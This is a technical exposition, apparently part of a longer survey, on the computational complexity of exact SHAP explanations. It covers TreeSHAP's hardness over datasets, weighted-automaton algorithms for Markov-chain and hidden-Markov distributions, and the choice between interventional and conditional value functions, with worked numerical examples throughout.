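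With thousands of rows and dozens of features, a raw dataset is hard to compute with and poorly approximates the conditional distribution. Fitting a family with few parameters reduces the approximation problem but requires assumptions about how the features depend on each other. Some families also make the computation easier, but naive Bayes does not.

### Why TreeSHAP cannot be repaired

The theorem also rules out a fast, exact version of TreeSHAP for conditional scores, because TreeSHAP takes its probabilities from a tree, and Van den Broeck and colleagues show that a tree can store any dataset.

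The tree tests the features in order, starting with X₁. As soon as no row matches a path, the path ends in a leaf with probability 0. A path that matches a complete row ends in a leaf with probability 1/m, or k/m if the row occurs k times. For the rows 111, 011, 010 and 100, the tree has six tests and seven leaves. Four leaves have probability 1/4. The other three, which cover the inputs starting with 00, the input 101 and the input 110, have probability 0. Each row adds at most n tests, so the tree has at most about twice as many nodes as the table has entries.

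If each leaf also stores the value of X₁, the same tree is both the model and the distribution. A polynomial-time algorithm that computed exact conditional scores from such trees would solve the problem for every dataset, so the task TreeSHAP was designed to solve is #P-hard. The 2020 version of the paper concludes that TreeSHAP "cannot be fixed" to give exact scores in polynomial time. Lundberg and colleagues stated in 2019 that finding exact Shapley values for trees is not NP-hard. This holds for interventional SHAP, which Marzouk and colleagues list as polynomial over datasets, but not for conditional SHAP.

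Limiting the depth of the model does not help if the probabilities come from the full dataset. The theorem already applies to a tree with a single split that returns X₁. The Leaf estimator runs in polynomial time on such a tree, so its errors are unavoidable unless P = NP.

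## 2024: Markov chains bring back polynomial time

Under naive Bayes distributions and datasets, conditional SHAP is hard because the denominator P(x_S) can depend on all the known features at once. In a Markov chain, P(x_S) splits into factors that each involve only two known features. Marzouk and de la Higuera used this in 2024 to prove that computing exact conditional SHAP scores takes polynomial time for decision trees and several other models when the features form a Markov chain. They present it as the first such result that does not assume independent features.

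### A one-feature model on a chain

Let X₁, …, Xₙ form a Markov chain and let the model return Xⱼ. Take a coalition S without feature j. Let ℓ be the nearest member of S to the left of j, and r the nearest to the right. Once X_ℓ and X_r are known, the features beyond them add no information about Xⱼ. The value of S is therefore the expected value of Xⱼ given x_ℓ and x_r, and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities:

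$$P(X_j=a\mid x_\ell,x_r)=\frac{P(X_j=a\mid x_\ell)\,P(x_r\mid X_j=a)}{P(x_r\mid x_\ell)}.$$

If S has no member on one side, the condition for that side drops out.

The left neighbour in S can be any of j − 1 features or missing, and the right neighbour any of n − j features or missing, so v(S) has at most j(n − j + 1) different values. In a chain of 31 features whose middle one is the output, v(S) has at most 256 different values across 1,073,741,824 coalitions. If the output is instead a naive Bayes parent with 30 children, there are just as many coalitions, and each can have a different value.

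It remains to count the coalitions behind each value. If ℓ and r are the nearest known features, the features between them are outside S, and those further out are free. A coalition with k members takes its other k − 2 from the ℓ − 1 features left of ℓ and the n − r features right of r. The number of such coalitions is the binomial coefficient

$$\binom{\ell-1+n-r}{k-2}.$$

Multiplying by the Shapley weights and adding over k gives the total weight of the pair, but there is a shorter way. The Shapley weights describe a random order of the features, and only the features from ℓ to r matter. Of these, ℓ and r must come first, in either order, and j must come third. If d features lie strictly between ℓ and r, including j, the probability is

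$$\frac{2}{d\,(d+1)\,(d+2)}.$$

If only one side of j has a known feature, and m features (including j) lie beyond it on j's side of the chain, the weight is 1/(m(m + 1)). The empty coalition has weight 1/n.

The same method works for the other features. If feature i is to the left of j, revealing it changes the value only when no known feature lies between them. The change then depends on the nearest known feature to the left of i and the nearest to the right of j. The score of i is again a sum over such pairs, with the same weights.

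### Three features, then four

Let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be binary. X₁ is 1 with probability 1/2, and each later feature equals the previous one with probability 3/4. The model returns X₂, and the input is (1, 1, 1).

With nothing known, v(∅) = 1/2. Knowing either neighbour gives 3/4. Knowing both gives odds of 3 × 3 = 9, so v({1,3}) = 9/10. The value is 1 once X₂ is known, and the score of X₂ is

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac1{10}=\tfrac{17}{60}.$$

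X₁ raises the value from 1/2 to 3/4 if it comes first, and from 3/4 to 9/10 if only X₃ comes before it. It changes nothing if it comes after X₂. Its score is therefore ⅓ · ¼ + ⅙ · 3/20 = 13/120, and X₃ has the same score by symmetry. The three scores add up to 1/2.

So far the chain is also a naive Bayes distribution, with X₂ as the parent and the others as its children. The two families differ from the fourth feature on. If X₄ were another child of X₂ with the same probabilities, knowing X₁, X₃ and X₄ would give odds of 27 and a value of 27/28. In a chain, X₄ comes after X₃ and adds nothing once X₃ is known. The eight coalitions without X₂ then have six combinations of neighbours:

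| Nearest known on the left | Nearest known on the right | Coalitions | v(S) | Total Shapley weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | ∅ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| X₁ | none | {1} | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| none | X₃ | {3}, {3,4} | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| none | X₄ | {4} | 5/8 | 1/12 |
| X₁ | X₃ | {1,3}, {1,3,4} | 9/10 | 1/3 |
| X₁ | X₄ | {1,4} | 5/6 | 1/12 |

The score of X₂ is 1 minus the weighted sum of the values, which is 383/1440, or about 0.266.

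SHAP scores are linear in the model, so the same counting works for linear regression, which is a sum of one-feature models. This counting is not enough for a decision tree, because whether an input reaches a leaf depends on several features together. For such models, Marzouk and de la Higuera use automata.

### Weighted automata and transducers

A weighted automaton reads a sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet and returns a number. An automaton with m states consists of a start vector α and an end vector β, each with m entries, and one m × m matrix A_σ for every symbol σ. The score of a sequence w = w₁…wₙ is

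$$f(w)=\alpha^{\top}A_{w_1}A_{w_2}\cdots A_{w_n}\,\beta.$$

The model that returns X₂ is an automaton with three states: nothing read yet, one symbol read, and second symbol equal to 1. Its matrices are

$$A_0=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with α = (1, 0, 0) and β = (0, 0, 1). The sequence 110 leads from the first state to the second, then to the third, where it stays, so the score is 1. The sequence 101 has no way out of the second state, because that row of A₀ is zero, and the score is 0.

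The entries can be any real numbers. With probabilities as entries, an automaton can compute how likely a hidden Markov model is to produce a sequence. Weighted automata are also equivalent to second-order linear recurrent neural networks. Researchers have used weighted automata in speech and language processing, and have extracted them from neural networks as more transparent substitutes. Marzouk and de la Higuera observe that nobody had given a formal reason to consider automata more transparent, and they intend their theorem to help supply one.

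A weighted transducer does the same for pairs of sequences of equal length. It has one matrix for every pair of symbols, and it multiplies the matrices for (w₁, u₁), (w₂, u₂) and so on.

The proof needs three operations on these machines.

The first is the product, which combines two automata f and g into one that gives each sequence w the score f(w)g(w). Its states are pairs of states, one from each automaton. If A_σ and B_σ are the matrices of f and g for a symbol σ, the new automaton's matrix is their Kronecker product A_σ ⊗ B_σ, which contains every product of an entry of A_σ with an entry of B_σ. Since (A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = AC ⊗ BD, multiplying these matrices along a sequence gives the Kronecker product of the two automata's separate matrix products, so their scores multiply at the end.

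Projection combines an automaton f with a transducer g into an automaton that assigns each sequence u the sum of f(w)g(w, u) over all sequences w. Its matrix for the symbol τ is the sum of A_σ ⊗ B_{σ,τ} over all symbols σ, where A_σ and B_{σ,τ} are the matrices of f and g.

Summation adds up an automaton's scores over all sequences of length n:

$$\sum_{w}f(w)=\alpha^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_{\sigma}A_\sigma\Bigr)^{n}\beta.$$

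For a binary alphabet, the left side has 2ⁿ terms, while the right side takes n multiplications by the same matrix. When the matrices have a single entry, this identity reduces to the product identity for sums over subsets. All three operations take time polynomial in the sizes of the machines.

### Coalitions as patterns

Marzouk and de la Higuera write each coalition as a pattern so that an automaton can read it. The pattern keeps the input's symbols at the known positions and has a blank, #, everywhere else. For the input 111, the coalition {1,3} becomes 1#1, which matches the sequences 101 and 111.

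They also rewrite the Shapley formula so that the coalitions in it have a fixed size. Let T run over all coalitions of size s, whether they contain i or not. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{s=1}^{n}\frac1s\Bigl(\underset{|T|=s}{\text{average}}\;v(T)-\underset{|T|=s}{\text{average}}\;v(T\setminus\{i\})\Bigr).$$

Coalitions without i contribute equally to both averages, so they cancel. In the three-feature chain, the differences for X₂ are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/10, and the score is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/30 = 17/60. The first average does not depend on i, so one calculation of it works for every feature.

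The formula in the 2024 paper assigns the weights to the wrong coalition sizes and omits the full coalition. It would give X₂ a score of 1/4, and the three scores would add up to 13/30 instead of 1/2. The theorem still holds, because it only requires each average to be computable in polynomial time. Marzouk and colleagues state the weights correctly in their 2025 paper.

Each average is a double sum, over patterns p and over the sequences z that could fill in their blanks:

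$$\sum_{p}u_s(p)\sum_{z}f(z)\,P(z)\,[z\text{ fits }p]\,\frac{1}{P(p)}.$$

Here P(p) is the probability that a random sequence fits p, which is the familiar P(x_S). The bracket is 1 if z fits p and 0 otherwise, and u_s(p) is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of size s if p represents one of them, and 0 otherwise. For 30 binary features, the double sum has about 10¹⁸ pairs. Slightly rearranged, the construction computes it in five steps:

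1. Multiply the model f by an automaton for the chain's probabilities P(z). The second automaton keeps the last symbol in its state and multiplies by one transition probability per symbol.
2. Project the result through a transducer that checks whether z fits p. This transducer has a single state. The new automaton reads patterns and returns the numerator of v.
3. Multiply by an automaton that returns 1/P(p). The product now returns v(S).
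4. Multiply by an automaton for u_s, which counts the blanks and checks the other symbols against the input.
5. Sum over all patterns.

For the second average, the machines ignore whatever the pattern has at position i and treat it as a blank.

For the pattern 1#1 in the example, step 2 adds f(z)P(z) over 101 and 111. Only 111 has output 1, so the sum is its probability, ½ · ¾ · ¾ = 9/32. The pattern has probability 5/16, so step 3 multiplies the sum by 16/5 and returns 9/10.

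Only step 3 relies on the Markov property. Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 would work for any distribution whose probabilities an automaton can compute.

### Carrying the factor 1/P(x_S)

The sum or product of two automata's scores is the score of another automaton, but the reciprocal of an automaton's score generally is not. Marzouk and de la Higuera call this the main difficulty of the proof. A machine that applied the chain rule directly would have to store every known symbol so far, so its number of states would grow like |Σ|ⁿ, where |Σ| is the alphabet size.

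In a Markov chain, the last known symbol is enough. If the known positions are i₁ < i₂ < … < i_s, then

$$\frac{1}{P(x_S)}=\frac{1}{P(x_{i_1})}\cdot\frac{1}{P(x_{i_2}\mid x_{i_1})}\cdots\frac{1}{P(x_{i_s}\mid x_{i_{s-1}})}.$$

Each gap between neighbouring known positions contributes one factor. The automaton's state records the current position, the last known position and the symbol there. The automaton multiplies by 1 at a blank, and at a known symbol by the reciprocal of the probability of reaching that symbol from the last known one in the number of steps between them. A short recursion computes these probabilities in advance by summing over the symbols at the preceding position.

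The sum of 1/P(x_S) over all coalitions shows how much this saves. Let H(r) be the total for coalitions whose last known feature is r. Such a coalition contains either r alone or some last known feature ℓ before r, so

$$H(r)=\frac{1}{P(x_r)}+\sum_{\ell<r}\frac{H(\ell)}{P(x_r\mid x_\ell)}.$$

In the three-feature chain, each P(x_r) is 1/2, a single step has probability 3/4, and a double step has probability 5/8. This gives H(1) = 2, H(2) = 2 + 2 · 4/3 = 14/3, and H(3) = 2 + 2 · 8/5 + 14/3 · 4/3 = 514/45. The sum of these three values, plus 1 for the empty coalition, is 859/45, the same as adding the eight reciprocals one by one. For 30 features, the recursion has 465 terms instead of 2³⁰.

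The table compares the families. Its last column lists what a calculation must store about earlier known features as it goes through the features in order.

| Distribution | P(x_S) | What the calculation must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | One factor per known feature | Nothing |
| Markov chain | One factor per gap between known features | The last known feature |
| Naive Bayes, parent not in S | Sum of two products, one per value of the parent | The odds of the parent, which can differ for all 2ⁿ sets of n children |
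| Empirical, m rows | Number of matching rows, divided by m | Which rows still match |
| Hidden Markov model | Sum over all sequences of unobserved states | The probabilities of the current state, given all known features so far |

In the last three rows, P(x_S) is a sum, so its reciprocal does not split into factors. A small automaton is also very unlikely to compute the reciprocal in another way, because computing Shapley explanations exactly is #P-hard for datasets. An automaton, like a hidden Markov model, can represent any dataset, and the other four steps would work unchanged. A polynomial-time procedure for building an automaton for 1/P(x_S) would therefore solve this #P-hard problem.

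### Decision trees and disjoint DNFs

A formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF, consists of clauses joined by "or", and each clause joins conditions on single features by "and". It is disjoint if no input satisfies two clauses. Marzouk and de la Higuera give the example

$$(X_1\land X_3\land X_4)\lor(\lnot X_1\land X_2\land X_3)\lor(X_2\land\lnot X_3).$$

The first two clauses disagree about X₁, and the third disagrees with both about X₃.

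Each clause is a pattern over the features in chain order, here 1#11, 011# and #10#. An automaton with n + 1 states in a row can check a pattern of length n by moving to the next state when the symbol fits and returning 0 otherwise. Placing the matrices of several automata along the diagonal of a larger matrix gives one automaton that adds up their scores, and its number of states is the sum of theirs. Because the formula is disjoint, the sum is 1 if the input satisfies a clause and 0 otherwise. If the clauses overlapped, an input that satisfies two of them would score 2. Disjointness matters even when the features are independent, because computing SHAP for arbitrary DNFs is still intractable in that case under standard assumptions, according to earlier work that Marzouk and de la Higuera cite.

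A decision tree with outputs 0 and 1 is a DNF with one clause for every path to a leaf with output 1. The clauses are disjoint because any two paths split at some test and require different results from it. A tree with 1,000 such leaves over 30 features becomes an automaton with at most 31,000 states. The tree may test the features in any order, since the patterns list them in the order of the chain.

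Because Shapley values are linear in the model, the result extends to trees with numerical outputs, where each clause is multiplied by its leaf's value, and to random forests and boosted trees that predict a number, where the trees are added up. It does not cover forests that take a majority vote, because the vote is not a sum of the trees' outputs. Logistic regression also remains hard, since it is already hard with independent features, which are a special case of a Markov chain.

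The method does what TreeSHAP was meant to do, but only for features that form a Markov chain. The two identical features form such a chain, because X₂ always repeats X₁, and the method gives each the correct score of 1/4 even if the tree tests only X₁.

### What the theorem assumes

Strictly, that last example falls outside the theorem, which requires all starting and transition probabilities to be greater than 0 so that every pattern has a positive probability and the algorithm never divides by zero. This assumption is stronger than necessary. The algorithm divides only by the probabilities of going from one symbol of the explained input to a later one, and these are all positive if the input itself has a positive probability. Division by zero can therefore happen only for inputs that cannot occur, as with datasets. A chain estimated from a dataset usually gives a positive probability to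 far more inputs than the dataset does.

A more serious restriction is that the features need an order. Words in a sentence and measurements over time have a natural one, but income, age and postcode do not. Marzouk and colleagues include the order in the description of the distribution and allow any permutation, but this helps only if a suitable order is known. Finding the chain that best fits a table of data means finding the order that maximises the total dependence between neighbouring features. This is a form of the travelling salesman problem, for which no fast exact method is known.

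A Markov chain may fit the data badly even with the features in the best order. If each feature repeats the previous one with probability 3/4, neighbours have a correlation of 1/2 and features ten places apart have a correlation of about 0.001. No Markov chain over binary features can reproduce data in which every pair has a correlation of 0.7, as in the simulation that Amoukou and colleagues used for their Leaf estimator, because features two places apart would have a correlation of 0.49. The algorithm then returns exact scores for a distribution that differs from that of the data.

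### From proof to program

Marzouk and de la Higuera write that their proof is easy to turn into a practical algorithm that extends TreeSHAP to Markov chains, but they do not report an implementation or running times. In their 2025 paper, Marzouk and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise their related constructions and that some of the polynomial factors could be improved.

Implemented literally, steps 1, 3 and 4 multiply the sizes of three automata. For 30 binary features, these have 93, 2,883 and up to 930 states, so the product has up to about 250 million states, not counting the model's own. Most of these combinations never occur, because all three automata track the position. A program that goes through the positions once needs to store only the last symbol of z, the last known position and the number of known features so far, which makes at most 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 combinations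 at each position.

With three possible continuations for each combination and 30 positions, one pass for one leaf of a tree takes at most about 173,000 multiplications. Computing all 30 scores takes 31 passes per leaf, one for the shared average and one for each feature. For a tree with 1,024 leaves and depth 10, this is roughly 5.5 billion multiplications, which take a few seconds. TreeSHAP's count for the same tree, LD², is about 100,000. A forest of 1,000 trees would be slow with this simple program, but feasible.

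The ctree method in *shapr*, an existing package for conditional scores, makes no assumption about the order of the features. For each coalition S, it fits a tree that predicts the features outside S from those in S. It then draws training rows from the leaf that matches the input and averages the model's outputs. It can capture dependencies that no Markov chain can express, but the values are estimates, and using all coalitions of 30 features would mean fitting about a billion trees.

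### One step beyond a chain

Marzouk and de la Higuera close by remarking that their construction extends easily to higher-order chains, such as n-gram models of text, if the order is small. In a chain of order g, each feature depends on the g features before it, so an ordinary Markov chain has order 1. For conditional SHAP with single features as players, the remark seems wrong even for order 2.

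Suppose the features are C₁, Y₁, C₂, Y₂ and so on, where C₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, each later C copies the previous C, and each Y matches the C just before it with probability 3/4. Each feature after C₁ depends on only one of the two features before it, so this is a Markov chain of order 2. If the model returns C₁ and the input is all ones, the expected output is 3/4 when one Y is known, 9/10 when two are known and 27/28 when three are known. The earlier Y features still matter once the last one is known, because the C features between them are unknown. The Y features therefore behave exactly like the children of a naive Bayes parent.

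Coalitions that contain a later C have the value 1, like those with a copy of X₀ in the hardness proof for datasets. As in that proof, the scores of C₁ for different numbers of extra copies at the end of the chain determine the total of v(S) over the sets of Y features of each size. These totals give the score of a naive Bayes parent with the same children. A polynomial-time algorithm for chains of order 2 would therefore solve the naive Bayes case, which is NP-hard if probabilities may be written with exponents. Exact copies violate the assumption of positive probabilities, but copies that differ from the original with a small enough probability give nearly the same equations.

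The remark does hold if the players are blocks of neighbouring features instead of single features. Cutting a chain of order g into consecutive blocks of g features gives an ordinary Markov chain of blocks, and the theorem applies to it. The chain's alphabet has |Σ|^g symbols, so g must be small. Each score would belong to a whole block, such as a pair of words.

The same example shows that conditional SHAP can be as hard as under naive Bayes even when the features form a tree in which none has more than three neighbours. The C features form a path, and each has one Y attached. A tree in which no feature has more than two neighbours is a chain, so limiting the number of neighbours gives no tractable cases beyond the chains that Marzouk and de la Higuera already cover. *Beyond Shapley* computes exact scores on larger trees, but only by averaging over fewer orders of the features.

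## 2025: hidden Markov models and the choice of value function

In a Markov chain, the last known feature makes all earlier ones irrelevant, which keeps conditional SHAP tractable. In a hidden Markov model, each feature gives only uncertain evidence about an unobserved state, so every known feature adds information about the missing ones. Marzouk and colleagues showed in 2025 that conditional SHAP is hard under hidden Markov distributions even for simple models, while interventional and baseline SHAP take polynomial time.

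### A hidden Markov model as a product of matrices

A hidden Markov model with s states has three parts. The start vector α gives the probability of each state at the first position. The s × s matrix T gives the probability of moving from one state to another. The matrix O gives the probability O[h, σ] that state h emits the symbol σ. Let D_σ be the diagonal matrix with the entries O[1, σ], …, O[s, σ]. The probability of an input is then

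$$P(x)=\alpha^{\top}D_{x_1}\,T\,D_{x_2}\,T\cdots T\,D_{x_n}\mathbf 1,$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. Multiplying out the matrices gives one term for each sequence of hidden states. The formula is also a weighted automaton with the matrix D_σT for each symbol σ, because an extra T at the end changes nothing when each row of T adds up to 1.

Suppose a machine is either faulty or sound, and a sensor reads 1 with probability 3/4 if the machine is faulty and 1/4 if it is sound. The two conditions are equally likely at the start, and the condition stays the same from one reading to the next with probability 3/4. After a first reading of 1, the vector for (faulty, sound) is (3/8, 1/8). Multiplying by T gives (5/16, 3/16), and a second reading of 1 gives (15/64, 3/64). Two readings of 1 therefore have probability 18/64 = 9/32, compared with 1/4 if the readings were independent.

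For tabular data, Marzouk and colleagues let T and O vary by position and allow the features to come in any order.

### The earlier families as special cases

All the earlier families are hidden Markov models with a particular kind of state.

| Family | What the hidden state records | How the state changes | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing | It stays the same | 1 |
| Markov chain, binary features | The value of the current feature | As in the chain | 2 |
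| Naive Bayes, binary parent | The value of the parent | It stays the same | 2 |
| Empirical, m rows | One row of the dataset | It stays the same | m |

For a dataset of m rows, the model starts in each row's state with probability 1/m. With the rows 111, 011, 010 and 100 from the earlier example, only the state for the second row can emit 011, so this input has probability 1/4. Marzouk and colleagues use a different construction, in which the state is the part of the row emitted so far. The four rows have nine such beginnings. From 01, the model moves to 010 or 011 with probability 1/2 each.

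For naive Bayes, the hidden state is the parent's value. It is drawn at the start and never changes, and each child's probabilities depend on it. If the parent is itself a feature, the first position emits the state. A dataset is therefore also a naive Bayes distribution, with an unobserved parent that has m possible values.

Conditional SHAP is at least as hard under hidden Markov models as in each of these special cases, so both hardness results from 2020 carry over. Limiting the number of hidden states does not help much, because two states are enough to represent the hard naive Bayes distributions if probabilities may be given as exponents.

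### Averages without a denominator

Naive Bayes distributions and datasets are both mixtures. The distribution picks a component r with probability q_r and then draws the features from a distribution P_r in which they are independent. Let v_r(S) be the value of coalition S under P_r alone. The two value functions combine the components in different ways:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\sum_r q_r\,v_r(S),\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\frac{\sum_r q_r\,P_r(x_S)\,v_r(S)}{\sum_r q_r\,P_r(x_S)}.$$

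The conditional formula updates the probability of each component given x_S, which requires dividing by P(x_S). The interventional formula leaves these probabilities unchanged. Because the weights q_r do not depend on S, each interventional Shapley score is a weighted average of the scores under independence.

Under naive Bayes with a binary parent, the average over mixture components has only two terms. Interventional scores then take polynomial time for any model whose average output is easy to compute under independence, by the 2020 equivalence between computing SHAP scores and computing average predictions. A general hidden Markov model is also a mixture, with one component for each sequence of hidden states. With thirty features and two hidden states, there are 2³⁰ sequences, too many to go through one by one, so the sum over them needs the matrix product.

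The main theorem of Marzouk and colleagues is that interventional and baseline SHAP can be computed for weighted automata under a hidden Markov model in time polynomial in the sizes of the automaton and the hidden Markov model, the length of the input and the size of the alphabet. The result extends to decision trees, regression tree ensembles and linear regression, which small weighted automata can represent.

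The theorem adds little for linear regression, although Marzouk and colleagues present it as an extension of LinearSHAP, a standard program for linear models that assumes independent features. The interventional value of a linear model depends on the missing features only through their means, so the formula used for independent features, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), holds under any distribution. One pass through the hidden Markov model gives all the means.

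### The formula for one score

The proof again writes coalitions as patterns with blanks. Let p be the pattern of a coalition without feature i, a(p) its Shapley weight, and z a random input. Write m(p, z) for the merged input that takes z's symbols at the blanks of p and x's symbols elsewhere, and mᵢ(p, z) for the same input with xᵢ at position i. For x = 111, the pattern 1## and z = 010, the merged input is 110. In these terms the score is

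$$\phi_i=\sum_p a(p)\sum_z P(z)\sum_u f(u)\,\bigl([u=m_i(p,z)]-[u=m(p,z)]\bigr),$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Marzouk and colleagues compute the three sums from the inside out:

1. An automaton with n + 1 states reads p, z and u together and checks, symbol by symbol, that u is the merged input. A second automaton does the same with position i fixed at xᵢ.
2. Multiplying each checker by the model f and summing over u gives two automata that read p and z and return f at the merged inputs. Their difference is again an automaton.
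3. Multiplying by the hidden Markov model and summing over z leaves an automaton that reads p and returns what feature i adds to the coalition.
4. Multiplying by an automaton for the weights a(p) and summing over p gives the score.

Every step is a product, a difference or a sum, and automata can perform all of these with a polynomial increase in size. The 2024 proof for conditional SHAP also needed the factor 1/P(p), which an automaton could compute only because of the Markov property. For baseline SHAP, the distribution in step 3 is a hidden Markov model that always emits the reference input.

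Taken literally, the paper's bounds imply that computing one score takes time that grows like n⁹, although much of this computation is unnecessary, as in the 2024 construction.

### The same calculation for a tree

For a decision tree, a shorter calculation gives the same scores and comes close to TreeSHAP. TreeSHAP's polynomial for a leaf with value c was c∏(zⱼ + oⱼt), where oⱼ records whether x passes the tests on feature j and zⱼ is a share of training rows. Under a hidden Markov model, zⱼ becomes a diagonal matrix Zⱼ. Its entries are the probabilities that each state emits a value that passes the tests. The totals for all coalitions of tested features are then the coefficients of

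$$c\;\alpha^{\top}M_1\,T\,M_2\,T\cdots T\,M_n\mathbf 1,\qquad M_j=Z_j+o_j\,t\,I,$$

where I is the identity matrix and Mⱼ = I for features that the path does not test. A known feature contributes the same factor in every hidden state, so it provides no evidence about the state.

In the machine example, a model that outputs 1 if the first and third readings are both 1 has the polynomial 17/64 + t + t² at the input (1, 1, 1). With independent readings it would be 1/4 + t + t², so the dependence changes only the value of the empty coalition. The first and third readings each score ½(½ − 17/64) + ½(1 − ½) = 47/128, and the second scores 0.

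The score for feature i comes from replacing Mᵢ with oᵢI − Zᵢ and applying the Shapley weights to the coefficients. Computing all the scores for a tree with 1,024 leaves and depth 10, with 30 features and two hidden states, takes at most about 18 million multiplications. The simple program for conditional SHAP under a Markov chain needed roughly 5.5 billion for the same tree.

### Why a dataset is easy

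For a dataset of m rows, the hidden state never changes, so the matrix product splits into one ordinary product per row. The interventional score is then the average of m baseline scores, each using one row as the reference input, which is how interventional TreeSHAP computes it.

Suppose the reference rows are 111, 011, 010 and 100, the model returns X₁, and the input to be explained is 111. If a reference row has X₁ = 1, changing it to the input leaves the output at 1, so every score is 0. If it has X₁ = 0, the output rises by 1 and feature 1 gets the whole increase. There are two rows of each kind, so the average scores are 1/2, 0 and 0. The conditional scores for the same model and input were 19/36, −1/18 and 1/36.

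A model that uses two features works the same way. Suppose it outputs 1 if X₁ and X₂ are both 1.

| Reference row | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

The averages add up to 3/4, which is the prediction (1) minus the average prediction (1/4). The calculation does not use the number of matching rows, the quantity that makes conditional SHAP hard to compute.

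Interventional SHAP over a dataset is therefore easy to compute for every model whose baseline SHAP scores are easy to compute. Marzouk and colleagues point out that baseline SHAP is interventional SHAP over a dataset with a single row, so the converse also holds.

A dataset also approximates the population much better for interventional SHAP than for conditional SHAP. In the earlier example with 30 independent coins and 10,000 rows, the conditional score of the only relevant feature was about 0.22 instead of 1/2. The interventional score uses all 10,000 rows for every coalition. It equals 1 minus the share of rows with X₁ = 1, so it is usually within 0.01 of 1/2.

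The theorem's practical gain is limited. A hidden Markov model removes the sampling error of the background rows, but it has to be fitted first, and a poor fit introduces its own error. Averaging over the training data is simpler and often accurate enough for trees.

### Global scores

Marzouk and colleagues also compute global scores, which they define as the average of a feature's local score over inputs x drawn from the same distribution. The automata in the local formula have x built in. In the global formula, the automata read x as an additional input sequence, and one more product with the hidden Markov model and one more sum give the average over x. The computation still takes polynomial time.

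For interventional SHAP, however, this average is always zero. Let g(S) be the average of f(x_S; z_S̄) when x and z are independent draws from P. Swapping x and z shows that g(S) = g(S̄). Feature i therefore adds opposite amounts to a coalition S and to the coalition of all features outside S except i. These two coalitions have the same Shapley weight, so the two contributions cancel. In the dataset example with the model that uses two features, feature 1 scores 1/2, −3/8, −3/8 and 1/4 on the four rows, which add up to 0.

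Conditional scores also average to zero, because the mean of E[f | x_S] over all x equals the average prediction for every feature set S. The paper's appendix nevertheless lists global conditional SHAP under hidden Markov models as #P-hard, probably a mistake where the local version was intended. Global baseline scores, however, are informative because they add up to the average prediction minus the prediction for the reference input.

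The mean square of a feature's interventional score would be more useful, and the same method can compute it. A weighted automaton that reads x computes the local score, so the product of that automaton with itself computes the square. In the example, the mean squares are 19/128 for feature 1, 11/128 for feature 2 and 0 for feature 3.

### How the answer changes with the distribution

The paper's summary table compares independent, empirical and hidden Markov distributions. Its entries are the same for decision trees, regression tree ensembles, linear regression and weighted automata, and the table below gives them for local scores. The rows for Markov chains and naive Bayes are additions that follow from the containments above and the 2020 and 2024 results.

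| Distribution | Interventional and baseline | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Markov chain | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Naive Bayes | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Empirical | Polynomial | NP-hard in the 2025 table, #P-hard by the 2020 theorem |
| Hidden Markov model | Polynomial | #P-hard |

The 2025 entry for datasets is weaker than the theorem of Van den Broeck and colleagues, and this also affects the last row. Marzouk and colleagues derive #P-hardness for hidden Markov models from naive Bayes distributions, but the 2020 theorem claims only NP-hardness for naive Bayes. The theorem for datasets directly supports the #P-hardness entry for hidden Markov models.

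Interventional SHAP is computationally hard for tree ensembles that classify by vote and for recurrent neural networks with ReLU activations, even when the features are independent.

### What the interventional value gives up

The theorem makes a different quantity easy to compute, so its usefulness depends on whether that quantity answers the user's question. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) defends the interventional choice with a variation on the example of two identical features, in which X₂ equals X₁ only with probability p. The model returns X₁, and the interventional score of X₂ is again 0. For the input (1, 1), the conditional score of X₂ is ½(p − ½), which equals the earlier 1/4 when the features are identical (p = 1).

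Researchers have long disagreed about whether that 1/4 is an error. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes this as a debate about indirect influence. Merrick and Taly (2019) object to giving any credit to a feature that has no effect on the model, and prove that interventional scores never do so. Adler and colleagues consider such credit desirable. For example, a lending model that does not directly use an applicant's ethnicity may still depend on it through the postcode, and a score of zero would hide this.

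Interventional scores suit debugging and conditional scores suit predictive importance, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). It contrasts Janzing and colleagues, who recommend the interventional value for almost all uses, with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who took the opposite position for risk management because, they argued, points outside the data can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

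The four-row dataset shows how much inputs outside the data can matter. For the model that uses two features, combining the eight coalitions with the four rows produces 32 merged inputs. Six of them are not in the dataset (110 occurs four times and 101 twice). A second model, which outputs 1 only if all three features are 1, agrees with the first on every row of the dataset but differs from it on 110.

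| Model | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if X₁ = X₂ = 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 0 | 4/9, 1/9, 7/36 |
| 1 if X₁ = X₂ = X₃ = 1 | 3/8, 1/8, 1/4 | 4/9, 1/9, 7/36 |

On interventional scores, feature 3 goes from irrelevant in one model to second place in the other because the models' outputs differ on an input that never occurs. The conditional scores are the same for both models, and they rank feature 3 above feature 2 even for the model that ignores feature 3.

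*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applications with real data to argue that neither value function is right in general. One application asked which genes drive a type of blood cancer. According to *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023), the conditional scores identified more of the true underlying variables in that case. A researcher studying a disease wants to understand the patients' biology and uses the model only as a means of learning about it.

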